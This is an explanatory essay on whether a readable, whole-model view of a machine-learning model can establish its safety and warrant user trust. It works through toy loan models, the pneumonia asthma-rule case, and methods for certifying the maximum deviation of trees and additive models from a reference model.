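# Interpretability as a safety check and a basis for user trust: what a view of the whole model can and cannot establish

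## What it means to see a whole model

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models reach their outputs, and of how to build models whose workings people can follow. It matters most when a model's output decides something for somebody, as in credit scoring or hiring. People often argue that anyone who can see how a whole model works can check it for safety, and that its users then have good grounds to trust it. Researchers use "see", "check" and "trust" loosely, so this argument is hard to judge until each term is defined.

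A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot) describes how an algorithm learns such a function from examples of inputs paired with their outputs. The algorithm learns by setting the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a lender, the input might be a row of facts about an applicant, called features, and the output an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. After training, the function returns a number for any row someone could type in, including rows that describe nobody who has ever applied for a loan.

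Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that "black box" is not quite the right term even for deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers understand the operations and can look up every parameter, but they have no way to turn millions or billions of numbers into an explanation of, say, why the network mistook a cat for a dog. So seeing a model has to mean more than having access to it. One definition of interpretability, from the chapter *Interpretability* in an older edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result.

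### The whole model and the single decision

Suppose the lender's model turns an applicant down and the applicant asks why. "Your debt payments take up too much of your income" is a local explanation, which explains why a model gave one particular output. A global view describes how the model treats all its possible inputs. A safety reviewer mostly wants the global view, because the model may go wrong on someone who hasn't applied yet. Research has not always had that priority. Of the 50 papers on language processing in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), 46 dealt with local explanations.

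Either sort of account can come from the model itself or from a separate analysis. An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can read directly. A post hoc explanation is an account that somebody produces after training, usually because the model is unreadable. They might change one fact about an applicant and see how the output changes, or fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original. Such an account is separate from the model, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that it may not follow the true rationale of the predictions.

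*Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, uses "global" in a weaker sense, for post hoc methods that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Averages can hide effects that cancel out. If extra income raises the estimate for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the other half, a chart of the average effect is a flat line, and a reader would conclude that income doesn't matter. Such a chart covers the whole dataset but isn't a global view in the strict sense.

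### One loan model in three forms

An imaginary lender predicts repayment from three features: the applicant's debt ratio (the percentage of monthly income spent on debt payments), the number of payments missed in the past two years, and yearly income. It lends when the estimated probability of repayment is above 50%.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a "leaf", which holds the output. This lender's tree has four leaves:

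- Debt ratio above 45%: 10% chance of repayment.
- Debt ratio of 45% or less, fewer than two missed payments: 90%.
- Debt ratio of 45% or less, two or more missed payments, income above $60,000: 55%.
- Debt ratio of 45% or less, two or more missed payments, income of $60,000 or less: 25%.

Every possible applicant falls into exactly one leaf, so those four lines are the whole model. The conditions that lead to an applicant's leaf are an exact local explanation for that applicant. A reader can see that income makes no difference to someone with a clean record, and that at 45%, one extra point of debt takes an applicant from 90% to 10%.

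A linear score gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = 3 − 0.08 × debt ratio − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.02 × income in thousands of dollars

An applicant with a debt ratio of 30%, one missed payment and an income of $50,000 scores 3 − 2.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns that into a probability of 67%. A reader can work out the trade-offs between inputs directly from the weights, and they are the same for every applicant. One missed payment lowers the score as much as about 11 extra points of debt ratio, and offsetting it takes $45,000 of extra income.

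The effect on the probability is harder to see. A second missed payment would lower this applicant's probability from 67% to 45%, but the same 0.9-point drop in score would lower the probability for an applicant with a score of 4 only from 98% to 96%. Molnar's chapter *GLM, GAM and more* lists this kind of conversion among the things that make a linear model less interpretable.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

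g(f(x)) = f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd)

Here x1 to xd are the features (three of them, for this lender) and f(x) is the model's output. Each of f1 to fd is a shape function, the curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the score. The link function g connects the output to the score. For the lender it converts a probability p into log(p/(1 − p)), which simply undoes the logistic function. If every curve is a straight line, the result is the linear score again, with the constant 3 folded into one of the lines. The lender's GAM might have these curves:

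| Feature | What its curve adds to the score |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +1.2 up to 30%, falling to 0 at 40% and to −2.5 at 50%, then flat |
| Missed payments | +0.5 for none, 0 for one, −1.2 for two, −1.4 for three or more |
| Income | −0.8 up to $20,000, rising steadily to +0.8 at $80,000, then flat |

A reader can now see where a feature matters as well as how much. Debt has no effect below 30%, and most of its negative effect comes between 40% and 50%. The second missed payment is much worse than the third.

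Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared a tree and a GAM in this way on a sample of American mortgage data, so the example isn't far from practice. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 46%, no missed payments and an income of $150,000, the tree gives a 10% chance of repayment, the linear score 91% and the GAM 45%. Anyone with a calculator can discover this disagreement before such a person applies, but reading the formulas won't show which of the three numbers is closest to the truth.

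All three forms become unreadable as they grow. InterpretML's *Decision Tree*, a page of documentation for a software library, warns that trees quickly become unintelligible with depth, and a full tree with 20 levels of questions has over a million leaves. A plain GAM can't express the tree's rule that income counts only for people with two or more missed payments, because each curve depends on one feature alone, so modellers add surfaces that depend on two features at once.

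The function inside a GAM is "fully observable over the complete input space", as *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) states, but a function can be observable without being understandable. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the two-feature surfaces that popular methods learn are so irregular that a practitioner can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models, if for any models at all.

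### Testing, verification and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution inputs are like the data the model learned from, and out-of-distribution inputs are unlike it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that classical statistical learning assumes that training and evaluation cases come from the same distribution. The lender could break that assumption by accepting applications from self-employed people after training the model only on salaried ones. The assumption could also fail without any visible change in the applicants, if a large local employer closed and people who used to repay no longer could.

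Rare inputs are a slightly different concern, because an input can come from the same population as the training data and still hardly ever occur. Wei and colleagues give the example of a human body temperature of 27°C, which is highly improbable but possible.

The function returns a number for these inputs too. Someone with an income of $500,000 and a debt ratio of 120% owes more each month than they earn, yet with no missed payments the linear score gives them a 97% chance of repayment, because the income term keeps rising linearly. A reader who thinks to try large numbers can easily spot this from the weights, whereas an ordinary test would reveal it only if the data included such a person.

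*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines testing as evaluating a system in several conditions and watching for defects. The failures found this way establish a minimum number, but safety requires assurance about the maximum. Verification aims to provide that assurance by showing that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that in practice a verifier searches for a counterexample, and the property is proved if none can exist.

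The lender might want to verify that an extra missed payment, with everything else unchanged, never raises the estimate. The lender can check this from one minus sign in the linear score, from one curve that never rises in the GAM, and by comparing four leaves in the tree. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) recounts that verification is NP-hard for neural networks in general, which means that the running time of every known method can become impractically long in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million neurons. For any of these models, a proof covers only the property specified, so the lender's estimates could all be badly wrong even if a missed payment never raises them.

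A good test score does not replace a view of the whole model, because it can hide rare failures. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 is of some unusual kind, and the model is wrong about all of them. A test on 10,000 random applicants will include about two, which lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. There is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the test includes none. A lender with a million applications a year will receive about 200. Even a test with no errors in 10,000 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. That calculation assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the test cases, and the score gives no bound on the failure rate for out-of-distribution inputs.

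The problem is worse for heavily used systems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that a language model may give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The paper's method forecasts such behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than developers test. This improves on counting failures, but it doesn't prove how the model will behave.

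A model can also get common cases right for a bad reason. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The flaw didn't lower its test performance, presumably because the test photographs of wolves had snow in them too. A wolf on grass would have been out-of-distribution. People who want to look inside a model often have this kind of failure in mind.

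### Three meanings of trust

A loan officer's confidence in the model she works with is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Her use of the model's advice is reliance, which an observer can record directly. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues for keeping attitude and behaviour separate, partly because a measure that suits one may be inadequate for the other. The two do differ in practice. An officer whose manager insists on the model's recommendations will follow them whatever she thinks of them, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust".

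*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies of appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Someone who follows a model more often does not necessarily rely on it more appropriately. An officer who follows every approval and refusal from a 95%-accurate model will be right 95% of the time without showing that she can tell its good advice from its bad.

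*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) uses "trustworthiness" to mean whether the model deserves confidence, which is a fact about the model. Trustworthiness influences how people feel about the model but doesn't determine it, since users can distrust a reliable model or trust a poor one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. By that definition, an officer who trusts a model because its charts look professional has unwarranted trust, even if the model is good. The same paper ties warranted trust to a particular "contract", something specific that the model can be counted on to do. For example, the lender's model might deserve confidence about salaried applicants but not about self-employed ones.

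## The argument that an inspectable model is a safer model

Part of the case for readable models comes from engineers at Siemens who wanted to use machine learning where a wrong output could kill someone. *Learning Regression Models with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (Otte, 2013) states that in such applications the model has to be correct for all possible inputs. Training data can't establish this, because they are almost always limited and may leave out some operating conditions. So engineers need to know what the model has learned, and especially how it extrapolates to inputs unlike any in the data.

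Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, plotted the output of a support vector machine, a type of model that separates two classes by fitting a boundary between them. The model did acceptably well on the available data, but its output changed arbitrarily in a region with no data. This is easy to see in a plot when the model has two inputs, but with twenty inputs such behaviour is more likely and much harder to find.

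### Small models that an expert can check one by one

Nusser and colleagues split the problem among submodels that each use only two or three inputs, so that an expert can look at a plot of everything a submodel does.

Suppose a car's electronics must sort sensor readings into "crash" and "no crash". The engineers first choose a preferred class, here "no crash", which no submodel may misclassify. An algorithm then looks for the pair of inputs with which a small submodel can detect the most crashes without a false alarm on the training data. It sets aside the crashes that this submodel detected and repeats the search on the remaining data. The finished system reports a crash if any submodel does.

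Any one submodel can raise the alarm, so the expert can rule out false alarms by checking each plot separately. If every "crash" region in every plot really does mean a crash, whatever the other inputs are, the whole system can't raise a false alarm. Missed crashes are harder to rule out. The system misses a crash only if every submodel misses it, so the expert has to consider all the plots together.

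In a demonstration on artificial data with three inputs, the first submodel missed 53 of the 150 cases it was supposed to catch, and adding a second reduced the misses to four. When the researchers swapped the preferred class, no pair of inputs was good enough, so they had to train a small neural network to combine two inputs into a new one, which presumably makes the plot harder for an expert to judge. They report that the approach is used in automotive safety electronics.

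### A readable formula with a capped correction

Otte's later remedy starts with a formula that people can read and adds an unreadable correction to make it more accurate. A cap limits how much the correction can change the output:

f(x) = a(x) + max(min(r(x), γ), −γ)

Here a(x) is the formula, r(x) is the correction and γ is the cap. If the formula gives 40, the correction gives 25 and the cap is 10, the output is 50. With the same formula value and cap, the output stays between 30 and 50 for any correction.

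Otte found the formula by symbolic regression, a computer search through equations built from simple parts such as arithmetic operations and sines. The correction is a Gaussian process, which predicts an output by combining stored training examples, weighted by how similar they are to the new input. Nobody can read a Gaussian process with thousands of stored examples as a rule.

Otte tested the combination on a robot arm with seven joints. The task was to predict the torque at a joint from 21 inputs, with 44,484 training examples and 4,449 test examples. The formula had 11 terms. The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the test torques, so always guessing the average torque would score about 1.

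| Model | Error on the test data |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.062 |
| Formula with correction capped at 5 | 0.022 |
| Formula with correction capped at 10 | 0.013 |
| Formula with correction capped at 15 | 0.011 |
| Formula with uncapped correction | 0.010 |
| Gaussian process method alone | 0.011 |

Torques in the training data ran from about −108 to +108, so a cap of 5 is tight, but the capped version still removes almost two-thirds of the formula's error. The uncapped version is the most accurate, but Otte points out that it does not improve safety, because its output could be arbitrarily wrong in the worst case.

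The cap limits the maximum deviation, which is the largest gap between a model and a reference that people already accept, in this case the formula. It does not limit the model's distance from the truth, so its value as a safety check depends on whether the formula is right where there are no data.

A reader can check some of this directly. One term multiplies the fifteenth input by 25.31, with inputs measured in standard deviations from their average. If that input is five standard deviations above average and the rest are at their averages, the formula gives a torque of 127, higher than anything in the training data. Someone who knows the arm would have to judge whether it would really need that much torque. Even expert knowledge is an imperfect guide, since a model derived from rigid-body physics had an error of 0.104, worse than the formula's. Otte suggests this is because the arm is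 light and hydraulic, so some rigid-body assumptions seem not to hold.

### Designing the hazard out

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) makes a more general version of the argument. It defines safety as minimising the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes, where a harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that people could in principle remedy, including not knowing the probabilities at all. For example, a lender who knows that a tenth of some group of applicants default faces a risk, while one who has never lent to self-employed people faces epistemic uncertainty about them.

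Ordinary training reduces the average error on the data, which addresses risk but does little about uncertainty. Where there are no training examples, the output depends entirely on assumptions built into the type of model. That is why the imaginary lender's linear score gave a 97% chance of repayment to someone who owed more each month than they earned.

Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow four strategies from safety engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, systems that fail safely, and procedural safeguards such as audits. Inherently safe design means removing a hazard instead of controlling it, as in their example of an airship without hydrogen. For machine learning, they recommend using models that people can interpret and leaving out features that don't cause the outcome. People can inspect an interpretable model and remove the parts that capture quirks of the data. They accept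 that this may reduce accuracy on standard tests. They don't count post hoc explanations as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule that makes the predictions.

I don't think the airship comparison quite works.

A readable model with a bad rule in it is as dangerous as an unreadable model with the same rule until somebody reads it and removes the rule. Readability makes a good audit possible, but it doesn't make a model safer without one, whereas helium keeps an airship from burning whether or not anyone inspects it.

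In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) applies the argument to decisions about people, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which explanations to believe.

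She also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
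- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that COMPAS and the short list have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data. Readers can also see what the short list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Typing errors also matter, because if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

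### The asthma rule

A popular example of the argument comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and returns to the problem with newer methods.

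Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of linear score that the imaginary lender used. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

The researchers were also testing a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

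The records showed who died after receiving the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without it. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive. An ordinary test wouldn't have caught this, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that a model gets high test accuracy by predicting such patterns.

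The researchers found the asthma rule by reading the rule-based system, and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. They could have repaired the networks in several ways, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried about other patterns they couldn't see. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing just one weight.

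For the later study, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model with ten added pairwise interaction terms on one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its AUC was 0.857, the highest of the five methods compared; logistic regression scored 0.843. The model again showed the asthma pattern, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list. It explains that the 1990s researchers didn't know about the chest pain and heart disease patterns because the rule-based system hadn't learned any rules about them. Although that system was readable, inspecting it had not revealed problems that were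 obvious in the later model.

Reading the curves also exposed a gap in the records. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated them all as normal and entered zero. The authors weren't sure what risk a model should predict in that range.

To repair the asthma problem, they suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term is added to the score separately, so either change leaves the other terms as they are. Doctors have to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, because the data can't show this when so many of the asthma patients had intensive care.

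### The case for accuracy and testing

Many people in medicine think this emphasis on readability is a mistake. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

Opponents of the requirement argue that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe metformin and many antidepressants because they help patients, even without a complete account of how they work. On this view, testing is what justifies using a model, and choosing a less accurate one because it is easier to read will harm patients. The 1990s figures give some idea of the loss of accuracy. Given one patient who died and one who survived, logistic regression would rank them in the wrong order 23% of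 the time, compared with 14% for the neural network.

Rudin would answer that the accuracy gap is usually small when the data consist of meaningful features. The later pneumonia results support her, since the readable model was the most accurate of the five. Otte's robot arm is a counterexample, because the formula alone had more than five times the error of the Gaussian process method. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model seems to depend on the task, so developers have to measure it each time.

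Some of the publications in the review also argue that a drug's effects transfer between hospitals better than a model's performance does. One model for detecting a diabetic eye disease outperformed experts during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that people can discover such weaknesses from an open account of how developers built and tested the model. They add that a model can give a rational-seeming explanation for a wrong answer. However, they are persuaded by the case against letting unexplainable systems act autonomously.

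The asthma case is awkward for both sides. A defender of testing can fairly say that the researchers had measured the wrong thing. Caruana's 2022 slides similarly describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. But the right test would have meant withholding intensive care from asthma patients to see how many died, and Caruana and colleagues observe that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. Somebody had to find the problem without that test, and in this case they did so by reading a rule and applying some medical knowledge.

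### Four premises

Finding a fault is much easier than establishing that there are none. The pneumonia researchers needed to notice only one bad rule. Otte's standard, correctness for all possible inputs, requires the reader to be right about everything. To get from "people can read this model" to "this model is safe", the argument needs four premises:

1. People can make true statements about what the model does for every input.
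2. The reader notices what is wrong.
3. The reader knows what the right behaviour would be.
4. What the reader sees is the model itself.

If people who read a model can't make true statements about how it behaves on every input, they are in much the same position as people who test it. An engineer who has checked a hundred points on a surface doesn't know what happens between them without knowing more about the surface's shape.

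A fault can be visible in a model and still go unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, and their paper examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Rudin is more optimistic that people would notice faults. She discusses a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and nothing about the patient's health, and says this would not have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model. User experiments are needed to test whether people do notice such things. If they don't, inspection may even do harm, because a faulty model will seem to have been checked.

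A reader who doesn't know how a model should behave can see a pattern in it but can't judge whether the pattern is right. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew it was wrong. The same pneumonia model had a small jump in risk at age 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. A reader who guesses wrong could leave a fault in place or change something that was correct.

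Finally, a reader who examines something other than the model may find faults the model doesn't have and miss the ones it does. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a rule based on race could imitate the model's predictions fairly well. Someone who read that rule would conclude that the model uses race, though it doesn't do so explicitly. The 1990s researchers also read one model and drew conclusions about another. They had a good reason, since a pattern that strong in the data was likely to affect any accurate model, but they couldn't check whether it had affected the one they were drawing conclusions about.

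### What safety reviewers and regulators ask for

Safety reviewers have adopted much of the argument. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, treats interpretability as one way to provide assurance that a system will be safe enough. Ward says developers mostly need a global view, so that they can predict when the model will behave badly and correct it, while end users and accident investigators need local explanations. Ward accepts an approximate model as an explanation, so a developer could follow this guidance with a surrogate that Varshney and Alemzadeh wouldn't count as inherently safe design.

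Conventional engineering standards include a more demanding requirement, which *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls implementation transparency. Reviewers must be able to trace design requirements from the finished software, and deep neural networks don't allow this. Interpretability research aims to fill the gap, but Mohseni, Yu and colleagues write that nobody has proved the methods complete enough to do so. They also found that designers mainly used these methods to improve their networks, not to support a safety assessment.

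Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She criticises European data protection law for requiring only an explanation, without making clear whether it must be accurate or complete.

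Regulators have mostly asked for information about a model, without requiring that people be able to read the model itself. In their 2024 guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts asked manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A developer might be able to meet that requirement with good documentation and a post hoc explanation.

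The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The EU delayed the rules partly so that companies would have access to the technical standards they need to comply. Credit assessment is a standalone use, so European lenders have until December 2027 to meet the rules.

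## What can be proved about every input of a readable model

The first premise, that people can make true statements about what a model does for every input, holds for decision trees and plain GAMs, with a computer doing most of the analysis. Wei and colleagues showed how to find the input on which a new model differs most from one that people already accept, and how to measure that difference.

Their method has four ingredients:

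- f, the model under review.
- f0, the reference model, which people already accept as safe.
- C, the certification set, which contains every input the claim has to cover.
- D, a measure of the gap between two outputs, such as the difference between two probabilities.

The maximum deviation is the largest gap anywhere in the set:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f0(x))

If the largest gap is 0.2, no input in C, tested or not, receives a probability more than 0.2 away from the reference's. Otte's cap set a limit of this kind as part of the model's design. Wei and colleagues calculate it for a trained model. They also find the input that produces the largest gap, so a reviewer can examine it.

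They compare probabilities or scores instead of final decisions, because two yes-or-no answers can only agree or disagree.

### Choosing the reference and the set

The simplest reference is a constant, such as the average prediction. Better ones often exist already. Lenders have used the FICO credit score for decades, and doctors have a simple points score for stroke risk called CHADS2. In other fields, the reference can be a model learned from data and vetted by experts. Semiconductor engineers, for instance, will accept a decision tree only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it relies on make sense for the manufacturing process.

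A company can also use the previous version of its own model as the reference, once that version has been running for long enough. American regulators allow something similar for medical devices. A manufacturer that updates an approved device can try to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one, and a small maximum deviation would be evidence of that. But the reference may itself be wrong, and Wei and colleagues warn that someone could choose one that hides the new model's faults.

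The certification set should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, however unlikely, and it can go well beyond the training data. If developers trained a model only on men, they could include women in the set to find out how far the model might stray on them. The calculation does not depend on how common an input is. Wei and colleagues chose this because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody would have expected from the data.

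With many features, though, most combinations of values are nothing like a real case. One remedy is to draw a box around each of a set of real inputs, letting every feature move up or down by up to r. When r is zero, the certification set is just the real inputs, and the calculation is an ordinary test. As r grows, the boxes expand until they cover every possible input.

### Two trees

A decision tree gives the same output for every input in a leaf. If the model and the reference are both trees, the difference between their outputs is therefore constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. To cover every input, a computer only has to check the overlapping pairs of leaves.

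Suppose the imaginary lender wants to replace its four-leaf tree with this one:

- Income above $100,000: 85% chance of repayment.
- Income of $100,000 or less, fewer than two missed payments: 75%.
- Income of $100,000 or less, two or more missed payments: 20%.

Pairing the four leaves of one tree with the three leaves of the other gives twelve pairs, but no applicant can fall into four of them. For example, the old tree gives 90% in a leaf for people with fewer than two missed payments, and the new tree gives 20% in a leaf for people with two or more. No applicant can be in both leaves, so this 70-point gap never occurs. Among the other eight pairs, the largest gap is 75 points, for applicants with a debt ratio above 45% and an income above $100,000. The old tree gives them 10% and the new one gives them 85%. The new tree doesn't use debt, and that affects these applicants most.

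The maximum deviation depends on the certification set. If the lender never considers people with a debt ratio above 45%, it can leave them out of the set, which lowers the maximum deviation to 35 points.

Checking one tree against another takes at most as many comparisons as the number of leaves in one multiplied by the number in the other. Even for an unreadable tree with 20 full levels of questions, a check against an eight-leaf reference takes at most about 8.4 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. The model's structure is therefore what makes an exact check possible, and a model can have that structure without being readable.

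### One search per feature

A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so its highest possible score is the sum of the curves' highest points, and its lowest is the sum of their lowest points. A computer can find both by searching each curve separately, without trying combinations of features.

Take a GAM with three curves:

| Feature | Lowest value of its curve | Highest value of its curve |
|---|---|---|
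| First | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The totals are log-odds, and the logistic function turns them into probabilities of 0.076 and 0.924. A higher score always means a higher probability, so no input can get a probability outside that range. If the reference gives everybody a probability of 0.65, the GAM can go at most 0.274 above it and 0.574 below it, so the maximum deviation is 0.574.

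With 20 features and 100 possible values for each, there are 10^40 combinations, but searching each feature separately means checking only 2,000 values.

When the reference is a tree, the computer repeats the calculation inside each of the tree's leaves. That takes two searches per leaf, one for the GAM's highest score and one for its lowest. The lender's original tree and the GAM from the same example give these results:

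| Leaf of the tree | Tree | Lowest from GAM | Highest from GAM | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 45% | 10% | 1% | 51% | 41 points |
| Debt ratio 45% or less, fewer than two missed payments | 90% | 11% | 92% | 79 points |
| Debt ratio 45% or less, two or more missed payments, income above $60,000 | 55% | 8% | 69% | 47 points |
| Debt ratio 45% or less, two or more missed payments, income $60,000 or less | 25% | 3% | 57% | 32 points |

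The maximum deviation is 79 points, for an applicant with a debt ratio of 45%, one missed payment and an income of $20,000 or less. Such an applicant is not unusual, so the lender would probably want to know that its two models disagree this much about them.

Both models can also be GAMs. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's gives a third GAM, whose highest and lowest values are the largest gaps in score in each direction. Wei and colleagues left gaps in probability between two GAMs to future work.

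The separate searches assume that any value of one feature can occur with any value of another. This is often false in real data, so the worst case they find may be a combination that can't exist. The calculated maximum is then too high. It can't be too low, so any error will make a reviewer who relies on it too cautious.

Terms that depend on two features are harder to handle, because searching each term separately may not give an exact answer. In a small example from Refaeli and colleagues, two such terms share a feature. The first term contributes −2 and the second 3 when the shared feature is 0, and these values swap when it is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, but adding the lowest value of each term gives −4, a valid but very loose lower limit. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their GAMs without two-feature terms. The accurate pneumonia model had ten such terms, so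 its developers couldn't have used the one-feature shortcut to get an exact answer.

### Forests and black boxes

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Few people would call it readable, but it has structure that a computer can use. Each input falls into one leaf of each tree, and all inputs that fall into the same leaves get the same output. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 ways to choose one leaf per tree. In most of these combinations the leaves don't all overlap, so no input can reach them, but far too many may be left to check.

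Wei and colleagues adapted a search that chooses a leaf from each tree, one tree at a time. At each step, the computer calculates a limit on the result by taking, from each remaining tree, the most extreme leaf that overlaps with the leaves already chosen. These extreme leaves might not overlap with one another, so inputs in that branch of the search may not reach the limit, but none can exceed it. If the limit is smaller than a gap the computer has already found, it can abandon the branch.

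A reviewer can stop the search at any time and will have the largest gap found so far and an upper limit that no input can exceed. The upper limit is the useful number for a safety check. If it is 0.2, the reviewer doesn't need to know whether the true maximum is 0.2 or 0.15.

Wei and colleagues allowed two hours per search. On census data, the upper limit for a random forest fell as they added trees, perhaps because averaging over more trees makes the output smoother. However, larger forests also made the searches harder to complete.

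For a black box, a reviewer can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The computer tries to choose its queries well, and mathematicians can limit how far the best gap it has found may fall short of the true maximum. After q queries, the limits on this shortfall grow or shrink in proportion to these expressions:

- Both models are black boxes: (ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2))
- Both models are interpretable: (π / q)^(β/(d + 2β))

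Here v measures how much of the certification set comes close to the maximum, and a higher v makes the search harder. The number of features is d. For this purpose, Wei and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that divides easily into a few regions in which the output changes smoothly. The number of regions after overlaying the two models' divisions is π, and β describes how smooth the output is, with β = 1 for a function whose slope is bounded.

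They argue that v can be much larger than d/β for a black box, which makes the first limit shrink more slowly. But the second limit also shrinks slowly. With ten features and β = 1, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the limit takes 4,096 times as many queries. The exact methods for trees and GAMs are far more useful where they apply.

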